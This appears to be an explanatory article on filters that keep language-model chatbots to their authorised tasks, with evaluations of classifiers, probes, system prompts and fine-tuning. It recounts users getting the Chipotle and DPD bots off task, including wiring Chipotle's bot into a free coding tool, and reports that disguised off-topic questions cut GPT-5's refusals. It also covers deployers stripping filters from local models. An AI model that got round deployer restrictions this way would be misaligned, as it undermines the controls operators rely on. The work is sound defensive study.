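# Input and output filters against unauthorised task use of language models, and their removal in local deployments

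## Developers, deployers and users, and what each may restrict

A large language model produces text in reply to text, and its training covers so much writing that one model can usually explain an insurance policy, translate a letter, suggest a diagnosis and write software. A company that deploys such a model generally wants it to do only one or two of these tasks. Input and output filters, which are separate programs around the model, are one way to restrict it to those tasks. An input filter checks the user's text before the model answers, and an output filter checks the answer before or while it is sent. When either filter rejects the text, the surrounding software withholds the answer and usually sends a stock refusal instead.

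The developer trains the model, the deployer runs it or builds a service on it, and the user writes the prompts, which are the text given to the model. Whoever sets the rules decides which tasks are authorised. Unauthorised task use means getting the model to do any other task, harmful or not.

### The Chipotle chatbot

In March 2026 a story spread that Pepper, the customer-service chatbot of the American restaurant chain Chipotle, would answer programming questions. *Chipotle’s Customer Service AI Agent Goes Off the Rails* (CX Foundation, 2026) traced it to a LinkedIn post by Nishant Hooda, chief executive of the company Docket, and reported on 24 March that Chipotle had already stopped irrelevant conversations. *Should You Hijack a Corporate AI Chatbot for Free Tokens?* (Wright, 2026), published on the technology site Gizmodo in June, reported that developers had found Pepper would handle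 complex coding questions and write Python code. One of them, Maksim Soltan, then worked out how Pepper's chat window exchanged messages with Chipotle's servers. Rob Dezendorf, a technologist, made Pepper the built-in model of an open-source coding tool and published the result as ChipotlAI Max. According to Wright, Chipotle soon changed its product so that this no longer worked.

Pepper certainly exists, since Chipotle (2022) described it in a press release as the company's "concierge chat bot". The rest of the story is less well supported than the amount of coverage suggests. Neither Wright nor CX Foundation quotes the company about the coding or the repair. Hooda had something to gain from the story, since CX Foundation lists Docket among the firms that sell tools for testing such bots. Wright adds that Pepper dates from 2020 and runs on Amelia, a conversation system from the software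 company IPsoft, but does not explain how it came to write Python. Cheng, in the undated *The McDonald's AI Story Was Fake*, states that the Chipotle post was "confirmed Photoshopped". Cheng, who runs a network for London executives, gives no source for the confirmation and places the affair in 2024, so this is also weak evidence.

The dates do not quite agree either. In June, Dezendorf's project page, quoted in *ChipotlAI-Max* (Downes, 2026), still described the bot as live, more than two months after CX Foundation had reported the problem solved. Both could be right if Chipotle's first repair was partial, but nobody has shown that it was. Dezendorf's tool is probably better evidence than the original screenshots, because other programmers could try it, though Wright does not report having done so. Pepper probably did write code for some people, but the authenticity of the post that began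 the story is still disputed.

Other cases show the same thing with less doubt. In January 2024 Ashley Beauchamp, a London musician, could not reach a person through the parcel company DPD's chatbot and asked it for a joke instead. Fortune (2024) reported that the bot then called DPD "the worst delivery firm in the world". Beauchamp said it also wrote a poem on the subject and swore. DPD did respond, blaming a faulty system update, according to CX Foundation. In March 2026 a user on X recommended Amazon's customer support as a free way to use Claude, Anthropic's model. Later that month Ian Jacobs, an analyst at Opus Research, gave CX Foundation a new example of Amazon's shopping assistant acting outside its intended role.

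### Off-task requests and harmful requests

Suppose an insurer offers a bot that answers questions about its health policy, and someone asks it for a Python program that sorts a list of names. The request is off-task for this bot, even though the program is harmless and a general-purpose assistant would write it.

An otherwise acceptable answer can be a problem in some settings. *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software* (Zhou, 2026) gives the example of an assistant in a software platform for clinical research, meant to answer questions about the platform's configuration and documentation. If a user asks it which treatment to choose, a reply could breach regulatory limits or professional norms even if it were correct. The same reply might be entirely proper in a reference tool for doctors.

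Bots can also do damage by answering permitted questions wrongly, which task filters don't prevent. Air Canada's chatbot promised a customer a discount that was no longer available, and the airline lost in small claims court after arguing that the bot was responsible for its own actions. Discounts were part of that bot's job, so a filter that checked only the topic would have let the exchange through.

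Zhou puts harmful content and out-of-scope advice in one risk category and recommends refusing or redirecting requests for either, but they are rather different problems for someone building a filter. A harm filter forbids a small set of requests, such as those for weapons instructions, and should allow everything else, including requests nobody foresaw. A task filter allows only a small set, so it should block unforeseen requests.

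This makes the task filter harder to build in at least one respect, because the builder can collect examples of questions about a health policy, but no collection will cover everything else. Customers also say hello, complain, or mention a son's broken arm before asking what the policy will pay. Someone has to decide whether "what is a deductible?" counts as a question about the policy, and whether "should I go to hospital with this?" does.

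Deployers usually try a simpler measure first, a system prompt. This is a standing instruction that precedes every conversation and tells the model to discuss only, say, orders and store hours. Cheng correctly explains why this fails: the model treats the instruction as guidance, and a user can sometimes persuade it to go off topic. After the Chipotle story, Jacobs therefore advised enforcing the bot's scope in the product as well as in the prompt. Large deployers already put checks outside the model for other purposes. The abstract of Airbnb engineer Weiping Peng's QCon San Francisco talk, *How Airbnb Guardrailed Its AI Customer Support Agent* (2026), describes classifiers that examine both users' messages and the bot's draft replies for harmful content and attempts to trick the model. A task filter can check the same messages and drafts to see whether they fall within the bot's permitted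 tasks.

### How a filter reaches a verdict

Most filters of this kind are classifiers, which are programs that sort inputs into categories and normally learn to do so from examples labelled by people or another model. Researchers have trained classifiers to distinguish on-task from off-task prompts. Such a classifier gives each prompt *x* a score *s(x)*, say between 0 and 1, with higher scores for prompts that look more off-task. The deployer picks a threshold *t*, and the filter blocks the prompt if *s(x)* ≥ *t*.

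Two numbers describe how well this works:

- Recall is the share of forbidden requests that the filter catches, or P(*s(x)* ≥ *t* | *x* is forbidden).
- The false positive rate is the share of permitted requests that it wrongly blocks, or P(*s(x)* ≥ *t* | *x* is permitted).

Raising the threshold makes the filter more lenient, so it wrongly refuses fewer customers but lets more off-task requests through. Lowering it does the reverse. Reducing both kinds of error requires a better classifier.

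Even a small false positive rate can make many of a filter's refusals mistaken. In an invented example, a bot receives 1,000 messages a day, 50 of them off-task, and its filter has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 2%. The filter catches 45 of the 50 but also blocks 19 of the 950 legitimate messages, so about three in ten refusals are mistakes. If only five of the 1,000 messages are off-task, which may be more realistic for a bot whose misuse has not spread on social media, the filter catches four or five of them and wrongly blocks about 20 others. Roughly four in five refusals are then mistakes, although the filter's recall and false positive rate are unchanged. To estimate what share of its refusals will be mistakes, a deployer therefore needs to know how often users send off-task messages as well as the filter's recall and false positive rate.

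The classifier only produces a score, so the software needs a step, called the enforcement point, that uses the score to pass the text along or stop it. Anyone who can edit the software at that step can switch the filter off without changing the classifier.

### Two situations

A trained model consists mostly of its weights, a very large set of numbers adjusted during training. Anyone who has the weights can run the model with fairly standard software. In a cloud deployment, the weights stay on servers that the model's operator controls, and users exchange text with the model over a network. In a local deployment, the weights are on hardware that the deployer controls, such as a hospital's own servers or a laptop.

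The easier case is an honest deployer who restricts its users, as with Chipotle (if the reports are right), DPD and the imaginary insurer. The deployer wants the filter to work and controls the system that enforces it, while users control only the words of their prompts. Users can sometimes phrase a request so that the classifier misjudges it, but they cannot remove the classifier. A hospital that runs a model on its own server, rather than in the cloud, can also restrict its staff to medical questions, provided that the staff do not administer the server.

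A developer may want to restrict a deployer who may not want to be restricted. *SecNeuron* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2025), a proposal for encrypting parts of a model, gives the example of a hospital that needs a model's help with diagnosis but is not allowed to use it to generate code. In a local deployment, the hospital has the weights and controls the machines on which any filter supplied by the developer runs. Wang and colleagues therefore treat the deployer as an adversary and assume that it can inspect everything in the model it has received. They also widen the definition of abuse to include any use of a function that the deployer is not permitted to use, as well as the production of malicious content. They point out that existing filters rely on someone to enforce them honestly. In a local deployment, only the deployer can enforce them, although it is the party they are meant to restrict.

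A developer can also restrict a deployer when the model runs in the cloud. If the hospital sends its prompts to the developer's servers, the developer controls the filter, and the hospital is in much the same position as any other user. Enforcement depends on whether the restricted party controls the machine on which the filter runs. The hospital can restrict its staff with one filter while the developer tries to restrict the hospital with another.

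### Why anyone would restrict tasks

The Chipotle coverage focused on cost as the reason for restricting such use. Companies commonly pay for language models by the token, a fragment of text about the length of a short word, so someone pays for every program the bot writes. CX Foundation thought Chipotle had risked spending significant sums on tokens, but Yafit Lev-Aritz, who teaches law at Baruch College, told Wright that the activity did not meaningfully affect the company's costs. Neither gave a figure. A few curious customers surely cost very little. A coding tool connected to the bot could cost more, because such tools send long stretches of code back and forth, and Dezendorf attributed the project's popularity to people who cannot afford paid coding tools.

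The law gives deployers only modest help against ordinary off-task use, so those who want to stop it will mostly have to use technical means. Joseph DeMarco, a lawyer who specialises in cybercrime, did not consider off-topic use of a public chatbot to be hacking and compared it to taking too many free samples in a shop. Lev-Aritz thought that Chipotle might have a claim under its terms of use, which limit the service to its intended purpose, but that damages would be hard to quantify. She thought Dezendorf's open invitation to do the same to other companies' bots was legally riskier.

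Liability is a stronger motive for restricting use in some trades. The Air Canada ruling means that a company may be liable for what its bot tells customers, and the company has probably never tested the bot's off-task answers. In regulated work, simply giving the advice may be an offence, as Zhou's clinical example shows.

A parent or tablet maker may want to switch off some functions when a child uses the device. Wang and colleagues describe a child mode that would disable social content and restore it later. The model runs locally, but the parent is the honest deployer and the child is the user, so a filter might be enough, at least until the child learns to change the settings.

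A deployer may not want to keep a filter meant to prevent misuse or enforce a licence. Wang and colleagues mention students who have a model write their assignments, and people who use one for phishing emails or harmful code. Once a developer has handed over the weights, it can no longer control whether the model is used in these ways. The developer may also want to restrict tasks for commercial reasons, because training is expensive and it could sell the same model to one customer for diagnosis and to another for programming. Cost and liability give a deployer its own reasons to keep a task filter running, but a licence gives it a reason to remove the filter, since a hospital that has paid only for diagnosis would then get programming for free.

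## Classifying prompts as on-task or off-task

An input filter trained on questions meant for one bot would have to be retrained for the next. Singapore's Government Technology Agency supports many applications built on language models and often has to protect them before anyone has used them. Chua, Chan and Khoo (2024), in *A Flexible Large Language Models Guardrail Development Methodology*, describe a filter designed for that situation. It reads the bot's system prompt as well as the user's message, so the same filter can work for any bot whose system prompt describes its job.

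The filter is a function F(S, U), where S is the system prompt and U is the user prompt. F returns 1 if U is off-topic for S and 0 otherwise, along with a score between 0 and 1 for how likely U is to be off-topic. If S tells an insurer's bot to answer questions about a health policy, "Does my plan cover physiotherapy?" should score close to 0 and a request for a Python program close to 1. If S describes a coding assistant, the physiotherapy question should score close to 1 and the Python request close to 0. The classifier therefore has to learn to judge whether a request fits a description, which is a more general task than recognising insurance questions.

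### Training on invented prompts

Before a bot launches, its deployer has no record of what users ask, so Chua and colleagues generated training data with GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model. They first defined a prompt as off-topic if it is irrelevant to the domain or scope in the system prompt, and listed difficult cases, such as very short messages and messages in several languages. They then had the model write system prompts together with user prompts that did or did not fit them. To keep the results varied, they changed the domain, style and length they asked for, added random seed words and adjusted the randomness of the model's word choices. This produced more than two million pairs, about half of them off-topic.

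GPT-4o wrote each user prompt to be either on-topic or off-topic, so nobody has to label the pairs by hand. But a high score on these pairs only shows that a classifier can match GPT-4o's labels on messages GPT-4o wrote. The score may not hold for real customers, who misspell things, paste in whole emails and ask about two subjects at once. Chua and colleagues recognise that the synthetic prompts may be biased, and they propose adding real ones once a bot is in use. The agency has used the filter internally since September 2024, but the reported results are for synthetic pairs and public benchmarks.

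### Comparing the two prompts

Chua and colleagues trained two classifiers on these pairs. Both start from small existing language models that turn text into vectors, which are lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings.

The bi-encoder first embeds S and U separately, using an embedding model (a model trained to produce such vectors) with 33 million parameters, which is tiny next to the models it protects. Further layers, trained on the synthetic pairs, adjust each text's vectors using the other's and then condense each text into a single vector. A last layer computes the score from both vectors. The first embedding of S doesn't depend on U, so a deployer can compute it once and store it.

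The cross-encoder joins S and U into one text and processes them together. It can relate any word in the request to any word in the system prompt, which should help with fine distinctions. However, it has to process the system prompt again for every message, and it accepts less text than the bi-encoder, which is a drawback for deployers with long system prompts. Chua and colleagues released both so that deployers could choose between accuracy and room for longer text.

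The two classifiers and several simpler methods were tested on the same 17,201 synthetic pairs, which were kept out of training. Precision is the share of a filter's refusals that are correct.

| Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-encoder, trained on synthetic pairs | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Bi-encoder, trained on synthetic pairs | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| GPT-4o Mini, asked whether the prompt is off-topic | 0.95 | 0.99 |
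| GPT-4o, told to refuse off-topic prompts itself | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| Comparison with six labelled examples | 0.94 | 0.63 |
| Cosine similarity of S and U | 0.97 | 0.42 |
| Cross-encoder before training | 0.53 | 0.93 |

The cross-encoder did well only after training. Before that, its precision was 0.53, while a filter that refused every prompt would score 0.50, because half the prompts in the test are off-topic. GPT-4o Mini, a cheaper OpenAI model, performed almost as well as the trained classifiers without being trained for the task. It may have had an advantage because a closely related model generated the test.

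Cosine similarity is probably the simplest of these filters to build. It is the cosine of the angle between two vectors *a* and *b*, calculated as *a·b* / (‖*a*‖ ‖*b*‖), and is 1 when they point the same way and about 0 when they have little in common. The deployer needs only a ready-made embedding model and a threshold. In this test the method was nearly always right when it refused a prompt, but it missed 58% of the off-topic ones. This is probably because a system prompt and a customer's question are different kinds of text, so even an on-topic question may not closely resemble the prompt. A threshold low enough to accept those questions will also accept many off-topic ones.

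Engineers still use similarity thresholds to filter prompts. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Support Railways Engineering Tasks* (2026) describes an assistant that first searches a database for passages relevant to the question. A filter then averages the cosine similarity between the question and each passage, and refuses the question if the average is below 0.3. Comparing a question with technical passages may work better than comparing it with a system prompt, because the question and the passages share more vocabulary. But the filter will refuse a valid railway question if the search returns poor passages.

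Speed isn't much of an obstacle for the trained classifiers. On an Nvidia Tesla T4, a fairly modest data-centre chip, the bi-encoder handled 2,216 pairs a minute and the cross-encoder 1,919, so either adds about 0.03 seconds to each message.

### From a score to a refusal

The deployer still has to choose the threshold *t*. This is easier if the scores are calibrated, meaning, for example, that about 90% of prompts scored 0.9 are off-topic. Chua and colleagues found that the cross-encoder's scores were close to calibrated on their synthetic test.

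Half the prompts in that test were off-topic, however, and a real bot probably receives far fewer. If a share π of real messages is off-task, and the messages otherwise resemble the synthetic ones, Bayes' rule gives the corrected odds for a message with score *p*:

odds of being off-task = *p*/(1 − *p*) × π/(1 − π)

If π is 1%, a message with a score of 0.9 has odds of 9 × 1/99, or 1 to 11, of being off-task, which is a probability of about 8%. A deployer who wants to refuse only messages that are more likely than not to be off-task would have to set *t* at about 0.99.

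In a test with equal numbers of permitted and forbidden prompts, precision is *r*/(*r* + *f*), where *r* is recall and *f* is the false positive rate. The cross-encoder's precision and recall of 0.99 therefore imply a false positive rate of about 1%. GPT-4o Mini's precision of 0.95 implies a rate of about 5%, so a small difference in precision means five times as many wrongful refusals.

Suppose a bot receives 10,000 prompts, of which 1% are off-task. A filter with 99% recall and a 1% false positive rate catches 99 of the 100 off-task prompts and also blocks 99 of the 9,900 legitimate ones. Half its refusals are mistakes, although its precision was 0.99 in the balanced test. With GPT-4o Mini's false positive rate, it would block more than 500 legitimate prompts. In general, a filter with recall *r* and false positive rate *f* has a precision of *r*π / (*r*π + *f*(1 − π)) when a share π of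 prompts is off-task.

The false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.11%, or 11 of the 9,900 legitimate prompts, for nine in ten refusals to be correct at this level of traffic. A rate that low is hard to measure. A filter that achieved it would make only nine or ten mistakes on the roughly 8,600 permitted prompts in Chua and colleagues' test, so a few more or fewer by chance would change the estimate a lot.

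Whether 99 wrongful refusals matter depends on what happens after the refusal. A customer who can rephrase the question loses a few seconds. A deployer can also use the score to send doubtful messages to a person instead of refusing them, an option Chua and colleagues allow for.

### Prompts that the filter's makers did not write

The classifiers did worse on prompts from outside sources. Chua and colleagues took public collections of harmful requests and paired each request with a randomly chosen system prompt, reasoning that a request for hate speech is off-topic for a bot with a narrow job. The bi-encoder caught 99% of the requests from HarmBench and 97% of those from TrustLLM, while the cross-encoder caught 83% and 78%. Both did worse on a set of harmful prompts with local content, of which the bi-encoder caught 86% and the cross-encoder 74%.

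JailbreakBench, another public collection, also contains harmless prompts, so it can be used to measure precision as well as recall. The bi-encoder had a precision of 0.84 and a recall of 0.82 there, and the cross-encoder had 0.76 and 0.68. The cross-encoder did better on GPT-4o's prompts but missed nearly a third of the harmful ones in JailbreakBench. It may have learned more about the style of the synthetic prompts, but the classifiers' different base models could explain the gap equally well.

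I'm inclined to discount the JailbreakBench precision figures.

 

Most of the harmless prompts in that collection are also off-topic once they are paired with a random system prompt. A task filter for a health-policy bot should refuse a request for a travel blog as well as one for hate speech, but the benchmark counts refusing the travel blog as an error. High precision on this test therefore means that the filter let most of the harmless prompts through, which suggests that it was responding partly to harmful content and not only to whether the request fitted the bot's job.

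In *Guarded Query Routing for Large Language Models*, Šléher, Brach and colleagues (2025) tested Llama Guard, Meta's family of classifiers built only to detect harm, on requests to a service that handled only law, finance and health. The larger version flagged 0.1% of ordinary web questions and none of the questions about machine learning. Llama Guard was right not to flag these questions, since they were harmless, but it would be no use for keeping a bot on task.

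### Filters, prompts and retraining compared

*Reducing the Scope of Language Models* (Yunis, Huo and colleagues, 2026) compares an external filter of this general kind with other ways to restrict a model, namely a system prompt and several retraining methods, using the same tasks for all of them.

They call the goal scoping. Let Q be all possible queries, D_rel the relevant ones, R the possible answers, and ⊥ a refusal. A scoped model is a function *f* from Q to R ∪ {⊥} that meets two conditions:

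- *f*(*q*) is an answer in R if *q* is in D_rel.
- *f*(*q*) = ⊥ for every other *q*.

The definition makes refusal the default. Yunis and colleagues also require the answers to permitted queries to stay good. If the permitted task is summarisation, a method that blocks every request for a poem but makes the summaries worse has failed.

They drew most of their prompts from Super-NaturalInstructions, a public collection of tasks with instructions and examples, and grouped them into types such as sentiment analysis, summarisation and program execution (working out the result of a described function). Two other collections supplied maths word problems and general requests, such as asking for a lunch recipe. In each experiment they permitted some types and forbade others, usually training on 2,048 prompts of each sort. They then tested the model on permitted types, on forbidden types included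 in its training data, and on forbidden types that were not included. The last test matters most for a deployed bot, because its users can ask for anything.

The six methods work as follows:

- **System prompt.** The model receives an instruction to answer only requests of the named types and to reply "I cannot answer that" to all others. The other methods include this instruction too.
- **Fine-tuning.** Further training teaches the model to give the correct answer to permitted prompts and the stock refusal to forbidden ones.
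- **Preference training.** The model sees an answer and a refusal for each prompt and learns to prefer the answer for permitted tasks and the refusal for forbidden ones. The version they used is direct preference optimisation, or DPO.
- **Circuit Breakers.** This method, which other researchers designed to stop dangerous output, changes the model's internal activations. Training keeps the activations for permitted prompts close to their original values and pushes those for forbidden prompts at right angles to theirs, so that the model can no longer produce a sensible answer.
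- **Fine-tuning followed by Circuit Breakers.** The two kinds of training run one after the other.
- **Probe.** A small classifier reads the unchanged model's activations after it has processed the prompt. The model writes an answer only if the probe accepts the prompt.

The probe is the closest of these to Chua and colleagues' filter, since it classifies the prompt before the model answers and does not change the model. Unlike the filter, it reads the model's activations, so the deployer needs access to the model's internals. Yunis and colleagues averaged the activations within each layer, concatenated the averages from all the layers and passed them to a small neural network, the only part they trained.

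In one experiment they permitted six types of classification and generation task, including sentiment analysis, summarisation and story writing, and trained the methods to reject program execution and maths problems. The model, Mistral-7B, has about seven billion parameters. The table gives the share of prompts rejected, so a perfect method would score 0 in the first column and 1 in the other two.

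| Method | Permitted types | Forbidden types seen in training | Forbidden types not seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.42 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.28 |
| Preference training | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.54 |
| Circuit Breakers | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.79 |
| Fine-tuning, then Circuit Breakers | 0.07 | 1.00 | 0.54 |
| Probe | 0.19 | 1.00 | 0.91 |

Fine-tuning does very well in the first two columns but is the worst method in the third. It taught the model to refuse requests for programs and maths problems, but the model still answered most other requests. The system prompt alone rejected more of the unfamiliar requests. A deployer who tested a fine-tuned bot only on the kinds of misuse in its training data would greatly overestimate how well it refuses other kinds.

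The probe rejected 91% of the unfamiliar types but also 19% of permitted prompts, with a large spread around that average. At those rates, the bot with 10,000 messages, 100 of them off-task, would make 91 correct refusals and about 1,880 wrongful ones, and few businesses would keep such a filter switched on. Yunis and colleagues then reversed the experiment, permitting maths and program execution and forbidding the other six types. The probe still caught 93% of unfamiliar requests, and its wrongful rejections fell to 4%, which would be about 400 messages for the same bot. Circuit Breakers caught 96% but rejected 16% of permitted prompts, and fine-tuning's detection rate improved to 52%.

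The unfamiliar types are also an imperfect test. The other eight types were already in use, which left question answering and general requests, and a broad collection of general requests presumably includes some for stories or summaries. A model allowed to write stories would have been right to accept requests for them, so 100% rejection may have been the wrong target.

Fine-tuning did best on the permitted work, scoring 0.46 on a rough measure of answer quality, against 0.25 for both the system prompt and Circuit Breakers. Those two methods inherit any weakness in how the original model does the task. Fine-tuning also became much better at rejecting unfamiliar requests when the forbidden examples were more varied than in the experiment above, where they covered only two types. Yunis and colleagues generally recommend starting with fine-tuning or a probe when varied examples are available,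 because Circuit Breakers are hard to tune and small changes in the length of training can alter their results greatly. Synthetic prompts like Chua and colleagues' are an easy source of variety, but using them with these methods would need to be tested separately.

The study tested only small models. The main comparison used three with seven or eight billion parameters, and a separate test of scale used versions of Llama, Meta's open model, with one, three and eight billion. The larger ones generally gave better results, and the probe did poorly on the smallest. Delcourt, Baek and colleagues got a somewhat more encouraging result for probes on small models. They permitted exam questions on science and mathematics and forbade questions on other subjects. Probes on Llama models with one and three billion parameters distinguished the two with over 90% accuracy at the best layers. System prompts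 were again unreliable. The experiment was small, as they acknowledge, and separating physics from history is a fairly easy task.

Delcourt and colleagues also argue for making refusal the default. Computer security has largely given up on listing every forbidden action and instead blocks access unless someone has granted it. They think a bot's owner should do the same.

### System prompts on stronger models

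Results from seven-billion-parameter models are a poor guide to how well a system prompt works on a large commercial model. In *OffTopicEval*, Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025) set up 21 single-purpose bots, including a bank helper and a medical scheduler, using only system prompts that specified what each bot should and shouldn't do. They asked each bot 50 permitted questions in English and 3,351 off-topic exam questions.

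Among the best models of 2025, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro refused 99.9% of the off-topic questions, OpenAI's GPT-5 98.4% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 95.1%. Claude Opus 4.1 refused only about 0.2% of the permitted questions, GPT-5 about 1% and Gemini about 5%. On the imaginary 10,000 messages, Claude's rates would give 95 correct refusals and about 19 wrongful ones, a better balance than the cross-encoder's 99 of each. The two tests are too different to rank the methods, but the results weaken the case for adding a filter to a strong model merely to catch stray questions.

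Cheaper models were much less predictable. Claude 3.5 Haiku accepted almost every permitted question but refused only 7.9% of the off-topic ones. Llama-3.1 with 8 billion parameters refused 25% of off-topic questions, and Llama-3.3 with 70 billion refused 70%. Google's Gemma-3 with 27 billion parameters refused 94% of off-topic questions in English but only 50% in Chinese.

After the user's message, Lei and colleagues added a reminder telling the model to go back to its system prompt. This raised Llama-3.3's refusals from 70% to 98% and barely affected its acceptance of permitted questions. With Gemma-3, the same reminder cut acceptance of permitted questions from 74% to 37%, so a deployer would have to test it on the model they use.

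Exam questions are an easy test of scope because they are clearly different from requests to reschedule an appointment. When Lei and colleagues disguised the exam questions as permitted requests, GPT-5's refusal rate fell to 63%, though Claude's did not fall. Relying on the system prompt also means the full model has to process every off-task message, with no second check if the user persuades it to answer.

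### A second model as the filter

A deployer can use a second language model to classify prompts, which keeps the flexibility of a system prompt but makes the check separate. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) describes such a system for agents, which are models that can take actions as well as write replies. For each agent, the deployer writes a "functional boundary" that includes an allowlist of the types of request the agent should handle and a blocklist of known attacks, to which the deployer can add out-of-domain requests. The filter model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, receives the boundary and the user's message and outputs "allow" or "block".

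The designers had also tried a fine-tuned classifier. It performed well on agents represented in its training data but worse on new agents, and it needed retraining when an agent's boundary changed. Chua and colleagues' approach could have the same problem, because it depends on the classifier handling system prompts it hasn't seen. Their two million pairs cover a wide range of jobs, which should help, but their strongest evidence comes from system prompts written by GPT-4o, which also wrote the training prompts.

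Language models can misjudge which requests are in scope. When Lei and colleagues used a Qwen-3 model the same size as the bot, it refused about 15% of permitted questions and answered 18% of off-topic ones. With its reasoning mode on, it answered almost none of the off-topic questions but refused 18% of the permitted ones. Qwen may do better as a filter, because judging a request is simpler than answering it, but deployers should test this on real messages before relying on it.

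The usual objections to using a second model to classify prompts are delay and cost. Šléher and colleagues measured accuracy and delay in their test of a service for law, finance and health. The eight-billion-parameter Llama-3.1 sent 96% of permitted queries to the correct subject and rejected 88% of off-task queries, taking about 63 milliseconds for a single query. GPT-4o Mini was nearly as accurate but took 667 milliseconds, because each query had to travel to OpenAI's servers. WideMLP, a small neural network that classifies a query by the words it contains, regardless of their order, took under 4 milliseconds. It sent 84% of permitted queries to the correct subject and rejected 91% of off-task queries.

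The word-counting network also rejected 94% of machine-learning questions, which were off-topic here, while the large models Llama and GPT-4o Mini each rejected fewer than half. There were only 128 such questions, and five of the seven off-topic collections consisted of toxic or hateful text, so the overall figures are limited evidence of how well the classifiers detect innocent off-task requests.

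### Several tasks and vague boundaries

A service with several permitted subjects can train one classifier for each and reject a query that none of them accepts. WideMLP does this with a single network that gives separate confidence scores for law, finance and health. Šléher and colleagues counted a query as off-topic if all three scores fell below a threshold. Raising the threshold from 0.75 to 0.99 increased the share of off-topic queries rejected from 73% to 91%, but reduced the share of permitted queries handled correctly from 94% to 84%. Some of the mishandled queries were sent to the wrong subject rather than rejected, but the deployer must still choose between rejecting more off-topic queries and handling more permitted ones correctly, as with a single task.

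The classifiers had no off-topic examples to learn from, and some performed poorly. A fine-tuned version of BERT, an older language model often used for classification, classified 99.9% of permitted queries correctly but rejected only 20% of off-topic ones. It had learned to distinguish law, finance and health queries from one another, and was confident even about queries on other subjects. Classifiers that compared each query's embedding with a few examples per subject were not much better, rejecting 35% to 42% of off-topic queries.

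*SCOPE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) offers a more principled way to choose the threshold. It trains a probe on the layer of an unchanged model that best separates permitted from forbidden prompts. It then runs the probe on M unseen permitted prompts and sets the threshold so that roughly a chosen share ε of them scores above it. If future permitted prompts come from the same mix, the probability of wrongly rejecting one is at most ε + 1/(M + 1). With 999 prompts and ε at 1%, the limit is 1.1%.

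This gives the deployer direct control over wrongful refusals, which the base-rate calculation shows are the main problem for a bot with little misuse. It does not guarantee that any particular share of off-task prompts will be caught, and that share depends heavily on how similar the forbidden tasks are to the permitted ones. In tests on travel and banking requests, Li and colleagues' probe could catch 95% of out-of-scope prompts without rejecting any permitted ones. When both the permitted and the forbidden requests were questions that bank customers ask, catching 95% meant rejecting 18% of the permitted ones. In another test, with 38 permitted kinds of bank request and 39 forbidden ones, a linear probe caught only 4% of the forbidden requests, which is no better than rejecting prompts at random.

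Rewording a permitted prompt can cause a filter to reject it, even when the task stays the same. Li and colleagues used a model to paraphrase 500 permitted bank questions without changing what they asked for. The linear probe rejected 13% of the paraphrases. A score based on how far a prompt's activations lie from those of the permitted examples rejected essentially all of them. Unfamiliar wording can evidently lead a filter to classify a permitted task as off-task, which is a particular concern if the filter was trained only on prompts written by a language model.

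Yunis and colleagues were more successful with narrow boundaries. For example, they could restrict a model to summarising news and have it reject requests for other summaries. Fine-tuning again needed varied examples of what to reject. A narrow boundary seems workable if the deployer can supply examples from just outside it, such as questions about a competitor's policy or a kind of insurance that the company doesn't sell.

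More data can't settle a boundary that the deployer hasn't decided on. Chua and colleagues point out that "off-topic" means little if the system prompt lets users chat about anything, and recommend their filter for bots with well-defined jobs. Most real system prompts fall between these two cases. If the insurer's prompt is only "help our customers", the classifier has no basis for deciding whether "should I go to hospital with this?" is permitted, and changing the threshold won't help. The insurer has to add a rule about medical advice, either to the system prompt or to a separate boundary like the one in *Persona Guardrail*.

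Some messages remain ambiguous even under a precise rule. "And what about my son?" could follow a question about who the policy covers or a request for a diagnosis. F(S, U) takes only the system prompt and one message as input, so it would return the same score in both cases.

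## Checking responses and whole exchanges

An ambiguous message often becomes clear once the model has answered it. If a user asks the insurer's bot "And what about my son?", an output filter can pass a reply that gives the terms for dependants and stop one that offers a likely diagnosis. It can also catch a bot that drifts off task while answering a permitted question, for instance by adding treatment advice to an answer about physiotherapy cover.

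Most of the evidence that responses matter comes from harm filters. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) tests how well classifiers can judge an exchange from the prompt alone. Four fine-tuned classifiers reached an F1 of 0.53 to 0.54 (F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and 1 is perfect). Llama Guard, without further training, scored about 0.10. The test is a little unfair to the fine-tuned classifiers because they were trained on prompts with responses. A classifier trained on prompts alone might do better, but it still couldn't determine which of several possible answers the model would give.

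A response can be just as uninformative without its prompt. "Yes, option B" could be a reply to a customer asking which plan covers a hospital stay or to a student asking which box to tick in a chemistry test.

### Output filters in single-purpose assistants

Some assistants with a narrow job already check their own answers. The railway assistant from the previous section compares its draft with the passages it retrieved and rejects the draft if its average cosine similarity to them is below 0.5. The threshold for questions is 0.3. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Support Railways Engineering Tasks* does not derive the two values, but a stricter one for answers makes sense because a good answer should reuse the vocabulary of its sources. The check does not compare the answer with the question, so an answer that draws on the passages but addresses the wrong question could pass.

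*Persona Guardrail* gives each agent a second allowlist and blocklist for its responses. The allowlist describes what the agent's answers should look like and which actions it may take. The blocklist includes confidential information and claims to abilities the agent doesn't have. The Qwen model that judges prompts also judges responses, and it can still block an answer after an attack has influenced the agent.

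An output filter can also lead to a repair instead of a refusal because, unlike an input filter, it has a draft to work on. *Carolina Guide* (2026) describes a university policy assistant that automatically corrects minor violations in a draft and rejects the draft only for major ones. For a task filter, that could mean deleting one sentence of medical advice from an otherwise useful answer about cover.

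### Holding a response or checking it as it streams

A model writes its answer one token at a time, and chat services usually display the text as it arrives. An operator can instead hold the answer until it is complete so that the filter can read all of it, but the user then sees nothing while the model writes. At 20 tokens a second, a 160-token answer takes eight seconds, and a long one could take minutes.

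Checking the text in pieces avoids most of that wait. In *SentGuard*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) estimated the extra delay by replaying stored answers, which averaged 160 tokens in 16 chunks. The filter took 36 milliseconds per check.

- One check at the end adds 36 milliseconds to the time the model needs to write the answer.
- Pausing the model after every chunk adds 16 × 36 = 576 milliseconds.
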